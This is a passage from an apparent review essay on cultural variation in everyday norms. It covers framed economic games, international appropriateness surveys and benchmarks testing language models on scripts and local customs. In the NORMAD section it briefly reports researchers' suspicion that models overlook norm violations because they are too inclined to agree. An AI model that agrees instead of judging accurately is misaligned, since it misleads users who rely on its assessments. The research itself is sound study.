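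Reynolds and colleagues could say that the white pupils had misread the letter, because the researchers had written it and knew what was going on. Usually nobody has that authority. The same report discusses a school reading test in which Captain Cook names some islands the Friendly Islands "because of the character of their people". Most white children chose "nature" as the meaning of "character", which was the majority's usage and the only answer marked correct. Black children often chose "style". The researchers argue that "style" was not wrong, because it was more common in black communities and is arguably the closer word in its colloquial sense.

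People don't have to belong to different ethnic groups to differ in this way. In a 1977 experiment that Reynolds and colleagues describe, physical education and music education students read the same two ambiguous passages. The first could be about a wrestling match or a prison break, and the second about an evening of cards or a woodwind quartet's rehearsal. The physical education students usually thought of wrestling and cards, while the music students usually thought of a prison break and a quartet. Most of them said that no other meaning had occurred to them as they read. In later versions of the experiment, more people noticed both meanings. The physical education students were all men and the music students all women, and a later study found that both sex and subject affected how people interpreted the passages.

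The researchers wrote these passages to have two meanings, and Steffensen concedes that experimenters choose or write texts to show the largest effect they can. Ordinary texts might rarely divide readers so neatly. Steffensen's counterexample is Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*, which British readers see as a story of class conflict between a young lecturer and his professor, and Americans see as a story about a clumsy academic trying to get a permanent job. This is one critic's impression and hasn't been tested in an experiment, but if it is right, a whole novel can fit two scripts without being designed to.

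Finally, pupils who agree that the boys are playing a game might still disagree about whether it is acceptable to insult someone's mother. Reynolds and colleagues wanted to know what pupils thought had happened, so they didn't collect ratings that would reveal this difference in standards. The wedding and illness studies have the same limitation.

### The same game under another name

Economic games are a closer test of norms because people have to act, with real money or points at stake. Researchers can keep the rules and payoffs the same and change only the game's name. If people then behave differently, the name must have changed what kind of situation they thought they were in or what they expected of each other, because they had the same information about the payoffs.

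Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students and Israeli pilots play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". Players of the "Wall Street Game" cooperated less, and most also ended up with fewer points, according to the Mitchell Hamline law school's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024). The name affected how people played from the first round, before anyone could react to the other player's moves.

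Before the games, people who knew the players predicted who would cooperate. They failed to distinguish the players who cooperated from those who didn't, and they greatly underestimated how much the game's name would matter. An observer of either game might have concluded that some players were generous and others selfish, although the name predicted their behavior better. This evidence comes from students and pilots playing an artificial game. It doesn't show that character never matters, or that the name of a real company or club would have as large an effect.

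*The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes the Maasai experiment, in which 100 men played 50 two-player games. Each player started with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could send some of his money to the second, and Cronk tripled the amount sent. If the first player sent 40 shillings, the second received 120 and had 220. The second player might then return 70, leaving the first with 130 and himself with 150. The players came from different places and never learned who their partners were. In half the games, the instructions included one extra sentence, "This is an osotua game."

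Cronk had interviewed ten local men about *osotua* two weeks earlier, and they agreed about nearly everything. An *osotua* relationship usually begins when someone asks for help. A partner should ask only for what he needs, and the other should give that much if he can. The gift creates no debt, and it is wrong to speak of "paying" it back. On this understanding, sending money to someone who hasn't asked for it has little point, though an outsider might expect a word for a lifelong bond to make people more generous.

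| Average | No label | "Osotua game" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of his money the first player sent | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| Amount the first player expected back | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings |
| Share of his money the second player returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |

These differences are all in the same direction, but the evidence for them is not very strong. The drop in what first players sent could easily be due to chance. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they look for a difference in only one direction. With stricter two-tailed tests, the drops in expectations and in returns would also miss the usual threshold. The men were also assigned by order of arrival, and the later half each day got the label, though the two halves were similar in age and number of wives.

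In games without the osotua label, first players who sent more expected more back, as one would with an investment. This link was weaker and not statistically significant in the osotua games. Second players in those games returned a larger share to men who had sent them less. This would make sense if they took a small transfer as a sign that the sender needed his money, but it makes little sense as repayment.

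The label could change a player's idea of the right thing to do, or what he expects of his partner. Cronk's question about expected returns helps a little, because the label was associated with lower expectations as well as smaller transfers. Gerkey (2022), in *Cooperation in Context*, found a related effect in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, using a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common fund that the experimenter increases and shares out among everyone. When Gerkey described the game in terms of the local fishing and herding collectives, the link between what people contributed and what they expected changed. Players there also cooperated far more than people elsewhere, which shows how little one can generalise from students. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, studied dictator games, in which one player divides a sum of money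 and the other has no say. They concluded that the wording evokes norms, which influence the choice.

The experiments can't distinguish Bicchieri and McNally's account from the pattern-completion theory, because both predict that a familiar name will change what people do.

In Cronk's osotua games, men who heard the same sentence and agreed on what *osotua* meant still sent very different amounts. The share sent by first players had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, while the averages with and without the label differed by only 7. The men may have disagreed about whether the word suited a game with a stranger or how much it required of them, or some may have needed the money more.

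People also interpret games that have no label. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) compared players who received a label with players who didn't. Some players without a label spontaneously associated the game with a familiar situation, and this affected their play in much the same way as a label. Leaving out the label therefore doesn't make a game neutral, because one player may be thinking of teamwork and another of business, and the experimenter will see only that they contributed different amounts. Similarly, the description of Nadia's dinner didn't say what kind of evening it would be, so Omar and Ruth each assumed one.

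A label doesn't always change how people play, though. Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017), in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, note that many studies used only a one-sentence label and often got much the same results as the unlabelled game. They suggest that players may not be able to tell clearly from such labels what to offer. "Wall Street" and *osotua* are unusual because they bring to mind a whole way of treating other people.

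Context effects also make it harder to tell when people really have different standards. Earlier studies had found that economics students and other students choose differently when profit conflicts with the welfare of workers, and had attributed this to personality. The three survey experiments in *Large Effects of Small Cues*, with students in the United States and Israel, showed that changing how participants saw the context could change their decisions. An economics student who would dismiss more workers may care less about them, or may have thought the question was an exercise in maximising profit. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask both groups what they thought the question was about, or tell them what it was about, and see whether they still disagreed.

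## Surveys of how everyday norms vary between and within societies

Surveys can show how much people disagree about ordinary conduct, such as eating on a bus or crying at work, because researchers can ask thousands of people in many countries the same short questions. The reading experiments and games don't show this. The survey results suggest that societies mostly agree about which acts are worse than others, but people within one society still differ a good deal.

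### Crossing behaviours with situations

In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974), 52 American undergraduates rated 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The behaviours included eating, kissing, arguing and belching, and the situations included church, a job interview, a bus and the student's own room.

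A full grid like this lets researchers separate the sources of variation in the ratings. A behaviour's average rating across all situations is its overall appropriateness, which was much lower for shouting than for eating. A situation's average rating across all behaviours measures what Price and Bouffard called situational constraint. Church, job interviews and elevators had low averages, meaning high constraint, while parks and students' own rooms had high averages. Some combinations also depart from what the two averages would predict. For example, shouting is out of place almost everywhere, but people expect it at a football game. Behaviours, situations and their combinations each accounted for a substantial part of the variation. In a companion study, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, certain groups of behaviours were appropriate only in certain groups of situations.

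Price and Bouffard then had 42 other students judge the situations directly. The students thought the more constrained situations had more potential for embarrassment and required people to watch what they did. Still, the constraint score depends on which behaviours are on the list. Church looked strict partly because the list included running, belching and fighting, and it would have looked more permissive if the list had included praying and whispering instead.

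### Tight and loose cultures

Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, applied the design in 33 nations, counting the former East and West Germany separately, as well as Hong Kong and mainland China. Between 2000 and 2003, they asked 6,823 people to rate 12 behaviours in 15 situations on a six-point scale. The researchers wanted to compare tight cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, with loose cultures, which have weaker norms and more tolerance.

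Participants answered separate questions about tightness by saying how far they agreed with six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." Pakistan (12.3) and Malaysia (11.8) had the highest tightness scores, and Ukraine (1.6) and Estonia (2.6) the lowest. The United Kingdom scored 6.9 and the United States 5.1.

People in tighter nations also tended to give lower ratings to the 180 combinations of behaviour and situation. The correlation between tightness and constraint was .55, so differences in tightness account for about 30% of the differences in constraint. Tight nations also had denser populations in 1500, more natural disasters and more conflict over their territory. Gelfand and colleagues think such threats make strict norms useful because people need to coordinate to survive. Correlations across about 30 nations can't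 establish this, and the researchers expect causation to run in both directions.

People in a tight culture might strictly enforce a rule that half of them resent, so tightness doesn't guarantee agreement. But the researchers also looked at the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples whether acts such as dodging a fare, getting divorced and taking a bribe are justifiable. People in tighter nations found these acts less justifiable, and their answers varied less (the correlation between tightness and variability was −.56). This is some evidence that people within tight nations disagree less with each other. Part of the lower variability may come from the scale, though, since answers can't vary much when nearly everyone picks the lowest one.

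### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

The largest survey of this kind is the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Local researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024, and Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The survey reused Gelfand's 12 behaviours and ten of her situations, and added three behaviours, which were resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

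Respondents answered on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The two middle answers were −0.5 and +0.5, so nobody could answer 0. A society's average can be close to 0 even if few of its members chose either middle answer, as with the town that was split evenly over Nadia.

Some participants also gave the main reason someone might disapprove of the behaviour. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that there was some other problem, or that no one would disapprove. The researchers then worked out how much each concern depended on the behaviour alone.

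| Concern | A scenario that raised it | Variation that the behaviour alone doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% |
| Lacking sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 79% |

People who find kissing vulgar in one place therefore tend to find it vulgar elsewhere, while laughter is inconsiderate mainly where it disturbs someone.

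Societies agreed closely about these concerns. Eriksson and colleagues split the societies in half by their moral values and compared how often people in each half named each concern. Across the 150 scenarios, the correlations between the halves were .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for lacking sense. The societies also ranked the scenarios in much the same order, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. According to the researchers, people who move abroad will usually find that a mundane act is about as acceptable there as it is at home.

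The concerns also predicted the ratings very well. People rated a behaviour lower in situations where they more often named inconsiderateness or a lack of sense, with a correlation of −.95. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because participants who saw nothing wrong with an act could answer that no one would disapprove, so the number who named any concern is already close to a measure of disapproval.

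To explain the differences between societies, the researchers measured what they call individualistic morality. They gave participants nine dilemmas, such as whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies scored higher if their members put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Sweden had the highest score (1.3) and Ethiopia the lowest (−1.9). Each additional point of individualistic morality was associated with an average rating 0.28 points higher, so the model predicts that Sweden's average rating is about 0.9 points above Ethiopia's, on a scale with a range of five points.

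The gap varies by type of act. More individualistic societies were especially lenient about vulgar behaviour but less lenient about inconsiderate or senseless behaviour. The difference for senseless acts almost vanished when the researchers accounted for how common people thought each act was, so people in individualistic societies may be quicker to treat an unusual act as wrong. Across all 150 scenarios, acts that people thought were more common also got higher ratings, with a correlation of .84. As with frequency in text, this correlation doesn't show whether people approve of acts because they are common or do them because others approve.

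### Changes over twenty years

Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those from Gelfand's survey for 12 behaviours in ten situations. Their main comparison covers 22 societies, with these average changes for nine of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
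| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 90.9% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36.4% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

The paper's title says that norms have become more permissive, but the overall rise was only 0.03 points. The larger changes partly cancelled each other out, and most behaviours that were inappropriate in the early 2000s still are. The results for crying and headphones are more informative than the overall figure because they changed in the same direction almost everywhere.

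Eriksson and colleagues had predicted that people would become stricter about inconsiderate acts and more relaxed about vulgar ones, but people became stricter about both. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as harmful because it offends others. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

Two surveys can't show whether the change was gradual or recent. The later survey also had a higher share of students than Gelfand's, where they made up about half of the participants. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, but that may not remove the whole effect of this difference.

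*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) compares ratings over a longer period in one country. In the study, 555 Americans rated 37 behaviours in Price and Bouffard's original 15 situations. Ratings of the 14 behaviours in both studies had mostly fallen since 1974, and those for fighting and arguing had fallen most. Like the previous comparison, this one found that people had become less tolerant of arguing, although the 1974 ratings came only from students.

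### Disagreement inside a society

Almost all of these findings are about averages. Gelfand and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between people lay between nations. It was 31% for a person's overall constraint score, which summarises all 180 of their ratings, and 13% for the tightness scale. The rest lay between people in the same nation, although that share includes measurement error, such as careless answers. For individual situations, the share between nations ranged from 9% to 36%.

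If 31% of the variation in constraint scores is between nations, the typical gap between two randomly chosen people from the same nation is still about 83% as large as the gap between two from different nations. (The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference.) Knowing someone's nationality therefore helps only a little in predicting how strict they are.

Gelfand and colleagues describe agreement within nations as high. Their index compares the variance of people's answers with the variance expected if people chose all six answers equally often, and it also rises with the number of items. For the 12 behaviours in a typical situation, it was about .95 out of 1. Working backwards, this corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly one point on the six-point scale. Random answers would vary much more, but one person could still easily call an act "somewhat appropriate"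 while a neighbour called it "somewhat inappropriate". The researchers had also subtracted each person's average answer from all their answers, which removes some of the difference between strict and lenient people.

There is less evidence about who disagrees with whom. In the 2023 American survey, the researchers averaged each behaviour's ratings across all situations and compared these averages between groups.

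| Groups | Correlation across 37 behaviours |
|---|---|
| Men and women | .98 |
| People over 40 and under 40 | .98 |
| People with and without a college degree | .99 |
| Liberals and conservatives | .97 |

All these groups put the behaviours in nearly the same order, but liberals and conservatives could still disagree about some of them, and individuals could disagree even more. The averages ranged from 0.71 for fighting to 7.70 for drinking water. With such a wide range, two groups can differ by half a point on several behaviours and still have a correlation of .97. Averaging over situations also hides disagreements about particular places. For example, the overall rating of 3.40 for praying audibly doesn't show whether people disagree about doing it in a classroom.

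These correlations can't be converted into the share of disagreement that age or ideology explains. Calculating that share requires individual ratings, analysed by group as Gelfand and colleagues analysed them by nation. Participants in the Global Study reported their age, gender, education, social status, religious belief and urban or rural background. The main results use most of this information to check the comparisons between societies, and don't include how much of the disagreement within a society each factor explains. The 33-nation study also gives no breakdown by religion, class or region. The Global Study's data are public, so researchers could calculate some of these shares.

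In Gelfand's data, national tightness scores from men and from women correlated at .84, and scores from students and from working adults correlated at .83. The groups broadly agreed about which nations were tight, but the exact ranking would depend somewhat on which group was asked.

### What people think others think

People may also keep following a rule that most of them privately reject because they wrongly believe that most others support it, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 100 people work in an office, and 80 of them wouldn't mind if a colleague cried at their desk. Everyone holds back tears because they expect disapproval, and they go on expecting it because they never see a colleague cry. In a survey, 80% would say that they wouldn't mind, but nearly all would say that most of their colleagues would. People's own opinions better predict how the office would react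 if somebody cried, while their beliefs about their colleagues better predict whether anybody will.

The question in these surveys doesn't clearly separate personal opinion from what people in the country generally accept. Gelfand and colleagues asked for "your judgment" of how appropriate a behaviour was, but they introduced the task by saying that everyone develops an "impression" or "feeling" for what is appropriate in a situation. One participant might have given their own opinion, and another might have reported the general view. If so, some of the disagreement within a nation comes from participants answering different questions.

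The six tightness statements are clearer because they are about the country. People in the same nation also gave fairly similar answers to them. This agreement doesn't prove the answers right, because in the office where nobody cries, everybody would agree, perhaps wrongly, that their colleagues disapproved of crying.

To detect pluralistic ignorance, a researcher has to ask people how appropriate they think an act is and how appropriate they think most people around them would say it is. If the second average is well below the first, people overestimate how much others disapprove. A question about how often people do it would measure empirical expectations instead. The Global Study included a question about how common each act was, but participants didn't predict other people's appropriateness ratings. The higher ratings for crying could therefore mean that people mind it less than they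 did or have realised others don't mind.

Even when asked separate questions, people who fear disapproval may hide their real opinion from the researcher too. Anonymous questionnaires, which the Global Study mostly used, should reduce this problem.

### Students, translations and short questions

None of these surveys of everyday norms used representative samples. In the Global Study, students made up 70% of the participants in the average society, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which used the study's ratings as a benchmark for language models. To check whether this mattered, the researchers compared students' average ratings with those of all participants in 54 societies with enough students. The two correlated at .98, but most of the participants were students, so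 this largely compares students with themselves.

A better check compares the samples with representative surveys. Societies' average belief in God correlated at .85 with the survey figures, and their average views on abortion, divorce and homosexuality at .73. The samples therefore reflect real differences between societies, though imperfectly. Nobody has comparable figures for everyday norms. Many averages also rest on few answers. The median was 54 ratings per scenario in each society, and sampling noise accounted for about a fifth of the variation between societies' averages.

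Student samples could be more misleading about how much people disagree than about their average ratings. Students, like those at Stanford who listed what happens in a restaurant, are close in age and education, so their ratings probably vary less than the whole population's. Sampling a single city creates a similar problem. All of Gelfand's Pakistani participants came from Hyderabad and all the Ukrainians from Odessa, so the results don't show how other parts of either country differ.

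*How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account of the Global Study, mentions that researchers had to adapt the survey where behaviours such as public affection were sensitive. They left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. If people there are much stricter about kissing than people elsewhere, the published figures understate how far societies differ.

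Translation adds further uncertainty. The Global Study used 41 translated questionnaires. Gelfand's team had one translator put the questions into the local language and another put them back into English, then compared the versions. This method catches some mistakes. In *The World at 7:00* (Guillaume, Baranski and colleagues, 2016), a study of everyday situations in 20 countries, a Japanese item about expressing "charm" came back as expressing "attraction", and an Estonian item about something being "undermined" came back as "hallowed". The method is less likely to catch a correct translation that brings different things to mind, as the word for "party" might.

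People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. People in some countries choose extreme answers more readily, and people often compare themselves with those around them. In Gelfand's results, Norway (9.5) scored higher than Japan (8.6) for tightness. Norway may have stricter norms, or Norwegians may have been judging their country by Norwegian standards. Guillaume and colleagues reduced such problems by having participants rank statements, but appropriateness surveys don't usually do this.

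Finally, a scenario such as "argue at a party" gives so little detail that one person may imagine friends debating a film and another a couple shouting at each other. Gelfand's team used focus groups to remove behaviours and situations with more than one meaning, and clarified some of the rest, for instance by explaining "talk" as having a conversation. People still draw on different experiences, however. When Guillaume and colleagues asked members of college communities to describe what they had been doing at seven the previous evening, the situations they described were most alike within Japan and least alike within South Korea.

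Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms differ between societies because people give different weight to the same concerns, not because behaviours mean different things to them. In the Omar and Ruth example, this would be a difference in standards. The close agreement about concerns supports this conclusion, but participants chose concerns from a short list, and people picturing quite different events can choose the same one. Two people might both say that eating at the workplace is inconsiderate, one thinking of a colleague's smelly lunch in a shared office and the other of a shop assistant chewing while a customer waits.

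## Tests of what models know about event sequences, roles and supplied norms

People who answer a survey about eating at work fill in missing details from their own scripts, whereas a language model can only use what it learned from text. To test how well models do this, researchers have asked them to list or order the steps of routine activities. They have also given models the same event while varying the stated setting, roles or local custom. These variations can help show whether a model lacks a norm or has learned it but fails to apply it. But nearly all of these tests accept only one answer as correct, so they reveal little about norms that people dispute.

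### Listing the steps

Early language models were bad at writing scripts, the ordered steps of everyday activities. In *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, Sancheti and Rudinger (2021) asked GPT-2, BART and T5 to write them, phrasing the request 16 ways. BART and T5 produced nothing usable. GPT-2 produced lists, but one had steps in the wrong order, with the cake placed on the table before it went into the oven.

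The researchers scored the lists with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words and short phrases a text shares with reference texts. GPT-2 scored between 3 and 6, depending on the phrasing. Fine-tuning it, or training it further, on step lists that people had written for other activities raised its scores to 31 or 32. Programs that removed irrelevant and repeated steps and corrected the order of steps added another one to three points.

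Some of the remaining mistakes were about roles. The improved system's steps for attending a wedding included making the guest list and inviting friends and family, which are jobs for the couple rather than a guest. Two of the researchers checked the relevant steps in pairs and found every pair in the right order, so a test of order alone would have missed this problem.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, tested the script knowledge of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with three tasks: picking the steps that belong to an activity, finding the first step, and putting the steps in order. Without further training, BERT scored about 1 out of 100 for picking steps and found the right first step 18% of the time. Given the right steps, it scored 64 out of 100 for ordering them, and Jin and colleagues concluded that it had captured typical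 order well. That conclusion may be too generous, because their measure rewards the longest sequence that two texts share, and a random arrangement of ten steps has on average just over four in the correct order.

The scores also depend on what counts as a correct script. Jin and colleagues used datasets with between 7 and 122 scripts for each activity, all by different people, but kept only the longest one for the final test. If the longest restaurant script started with booking a table, a model that had the customer walk in without a booking would lose points for an equally good description. Sancheti and Rudinger reduced this problem by comparing each list with many references. But they point out that a baker can mix either the wet or the dry ingredients first, and in a sample of lists they found no significant correlation between BLEU and their own judgments of quality.

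A language model can also mix up different tracks of a script. In *Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation* (2018), Weber, Shekhar and colleagues noted that a typical language model gives a high probability to contradictory events, such as a suspect denying the charges and pleading guilty. They built a model that first chooses a category for the whole sequence and then narrower ones, so that a case ends in either a conviction or a dismissal. Given one event, it picked the true continuation from six options 34% of the time, compared with 26% for an ordinary language model and 17% for guessing. A version without the hierarchy of categories did equally well on this test, so the improvement probably came from representing the sequence as a whole.

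### Newer models

Script writing has since become much more feasible, according to *ScEdit* (2025), and researchers have moved on to harder tasks. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) asks models to put shuffled recipe steps back in order. It uses recipes because most of their steps can only go in one order. The paper still reports performance gaps, which vary with the number of steps and the difficulty of the shuffle.

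Other activities have a looser order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) compared the sequence a model gave for business tasks with the sequence in a published framework. The framework divides ordering materials, for example, into seven steps, from reviewing requests to resolving problems with the order. With the main prompt, the model reproduced the exact published sequence only 24% of the time. This is a harsh measure, because seven steps have 5,040 possible orders and swapping two neighbours counts as a miss. Some of the framework's lists also have no natural order. According to the paper, a model will disagree with such a list about half the time, however well it understands sequences.

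Some researchers now use models to supply the standard order of events. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini describe an average person's day ten times and took the most common order of events as the standard routine. A nurse who works nights would seem to depart from this routine, although other night nurses would find the same day normal.

### Customs in five countries

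In some customs, a step's meaning depends on its place in the sequence. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes *taarof*, a Persian ritual in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A host who knew only a general dinner script might put the food away after the first refusal. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at recognising when *taarof* was appropriate on a set of role-plays called TaarofBench.

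Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, tried to extract such sequences from GPT-4o. They asked it for if-then statements about daily life in five countries, on topics such as breakfast, weddings and death. Over three rounds, they then had it fill in the steps between the two halves of a statement and continue with what happens next. This produced the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, a network of actions containing thousands of chains. Two native evaluators per country judged whether samples were specific to the country, whether the links between actions were correct, and whether whole chains made sense.

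| Country | Language of the prompt | Specific to the country | Correct link | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 40% | 97% | 83% |
| China | English | 81% | 87% | 70% |
| China | Chinese | 59% | 85% | 60% |
| Egypt | English | 57% | 89% | 96% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13% | 83% | 90% |
| Japan | English | 73% | 88% | 43% |
| Japan | Japanese | 56% | 83% | 64% |
| Indonesia | English | 40% | 81% | 72% |
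| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42% | 71% | 74% |

Tonga and colleagues conclude that prompting in English generally works better than prompting in the local language. English prompts gave better links in all four countries, but Japanese and Indonesian prompts gave more coherent chains than English ones. GPT-4o had evidently learned a good deal about Egyptian customs, because it used that knowledge when prompted in English, but its answers in Arabic were mostly generic.

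Statements that scored low for specificity could still be true, since a step such as washing one's hands before a meal is common to many countries. The evaluators never judged whether other families or regions do things differently, so a high score doesn't mean that most people in the country behave as the chain describes. A coherent, correctly linked chain could be typical of only one province. Giving the chains to smaller models as examples raised their accuracy on a test about 11 Indonesian provinces by about one point on average, and lowered it by slightly more than a point on a test about Arab countries.

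### Local traditions in India

In *Through the Prism of Culture*, Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025) tested five models on local Indian traditions. They wrote 12 cases with the help of sociologists, each with one answer based on the dominant Indian custom and another based on a local one. In one case, a mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village without upsetting anyone. All five models approved of the marriage, but many villages in the region require people to marry outside the village because neighbours of the same caste often belong to the same *gotra*, a group that traces itself to a common ancestor.

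The researchers scored the answers and explanations separately. They also repeated the test with a hint for each case, such as a reminder to consider the rules about marrying outside the village.

| Model | Correct answers (of 12) | Correct explanations | Correct answers with hint | Correct explanations with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
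| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Without hints, only Gemini did much better than chance, and it correctly explained only half of the answers it got right. All the models correctly answered and explained a case about the Nayyars of Kerala, among whom a wife stays in her mother's house after marriage. That case named the group and the region, which may have helped.

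The hints seem to show that models know more about local traditions than their first answers suggest. The researchers describe a procedure in which the model itself names the relevant tradition and region, so a better answer would come from knowledge it already had. But they list only one hint per case, and some hints nearly state the answer, so a weaker model may have learned something new from them. The results are also fragile, since Gemini's correct answers fell from ten to six when the researchers paraphrased the cases.

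A more basic weakness of the test is that the local tradition is always the right answer, so a model that always chose it would get full marks without knowing anything about India. Hints about local traditions push the models toward that answer. A fairer test would include similar cases where the dominant custom applies, such as a village where marriages between neighbours are common.

### One fact that reverses a verdict

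Even within one culture, whether an act is acceptable can depend on a single detail. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 judgments that show this. American crowdworkers received a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office. They then described circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected, by specifying people's roles, their other actions, personal attributes such as age, and features of the surroundings. For example, spitting is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in.

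One of the paper's examples shows why such judgments are hard to combine:

| Circumstances | Drinking soda |
|---|---|
| The person is actively working | Usually okay |
| The person is a waiter | Usually okay |
| The person is a waiter and is actively working | Not okay |

An office worker can drink soda at their desk, and a waiter can drink one on a break. From these first two rows alone, someone could reasonably infer that a waiter can drink soda while serving customers, but the third row shows that this is wrong. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can cancel a conclusion supported by earlier ones. Neither the role nor the activity alone determines what is allowed.

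Small models fine-tuned on NormBank chose the right label for new combinations up to 75% of the time. This is well above chance for three labels, but the labels are uncertain. When other people reviewed a sample of the situations, a majority judged only 55% of those written by crowdworkers correct, compared with 61% of those written by GPT-3. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what annotators knew. For example, one marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, who apparently hadn't heard of the custom, marked it as unexpected.

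NormBank's labels also mix what people do with what they think one should do. Its definition of "expected" covers both behaviour "required by duty" and behaviour that is very likely. For the friends who look at their phones at dinner but find it rude, either "expected" or "unexpected" could be the right label. A model can't learn the difference between what people do and what they think one should do from these labels.

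### Which mug?

People also rely on norms to work out what others mean. Someone cooking who asks for "the mug" probably wants a clean one, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) turns such requests into a test called SNIC. Each scene has a setting, a task, several objects and an ambiguous request, and the model has to pick the object the speaker means.

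Given only a description of the scene, twelve models averaged 44%, and GPT-4.1, the largest, scored 57%. Adding a second description in formal logic made little difference on average. Listing the norms as well raised GPT-4.1's score to 99.6% and the average to 71%. Abrams and colleagues take this to mean that the models can follow norms they are given but have little knowledge of unstated ones.

It could equally mean that the requests were ambiguous. The researchers first wrote 120 scenes and tested them on 210 people, who could select more than one object. They kept only the 51 scenes in which the intended object got the most votes or tied for the most, then used a program to vary these and make 9,000. People often disagreed even on the 51 scenes. For serving with clean items, 59% selected only the intended object and another 33% selected it along with others. For a library scene with both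 dirty items and books on the floor, only 31% selected just the intended object. On a scale where 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict, agreement was never above 0.22 and was below 0 for five of the nine kinds of scene.

A typical participant would also have scored well below 100%. The list of norms given to the models specified the reading the researchers intended, including which norm takes priority when two conflict. GPT-4.1 may have known that people cook with clean tools but been unsure whether the speaker wanted their own spatula or a shared one. A robot in that position could ask, but SNIC deliberately allows only one answer and no questions.

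### From a country to an explicit rule

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, tested how much cultural information a model needs. Their benchmark has 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home, and the model has to decide whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. It might learn only that the dinner takes place in India. It might also learn about a relevant value, such as respect for traditional ideas of cleanliness. Or it might get the rule itself, to avoid eating with the left hand. (PACT, a later test of whether models know where people disagree, reuses some of these items.)

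Three of the best models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, were right 51–56% of the time when given only the country and 59–63% when given the country and value. When given the rule, they were right 69–88% of the time. GPT-4 scored highest, at 88%, but it had also helped write the stories. Two graduate students who were given the rule were right 96% of the time.

The scores for the best five models depended heavily on which answer was correct:

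| Correct answer | Country | Country and value | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 75% | 62% | 94% |
| Unacceptable | 43% | 51% | 85% |
| Neutral | 26% | 45% | 42% |

Rao and colleagues suspect that the models noticed violations less often than compliance because they are too inclined to agree. The results for neutral stories, which neither follow nor break the norm in question, are harder to interpret. In one such story from Mexico, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule is that it is okay to compliment the food. The rule is irrelevant, so the correct answer is "neutral", but most people would presumably say that sharing lunch is acceptable. The students scored 98% on neutral stories when they had the rules, so people can learn to answer this way, but a model that says "acceptable" hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything about Mexico.

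### When the supplied norm is false

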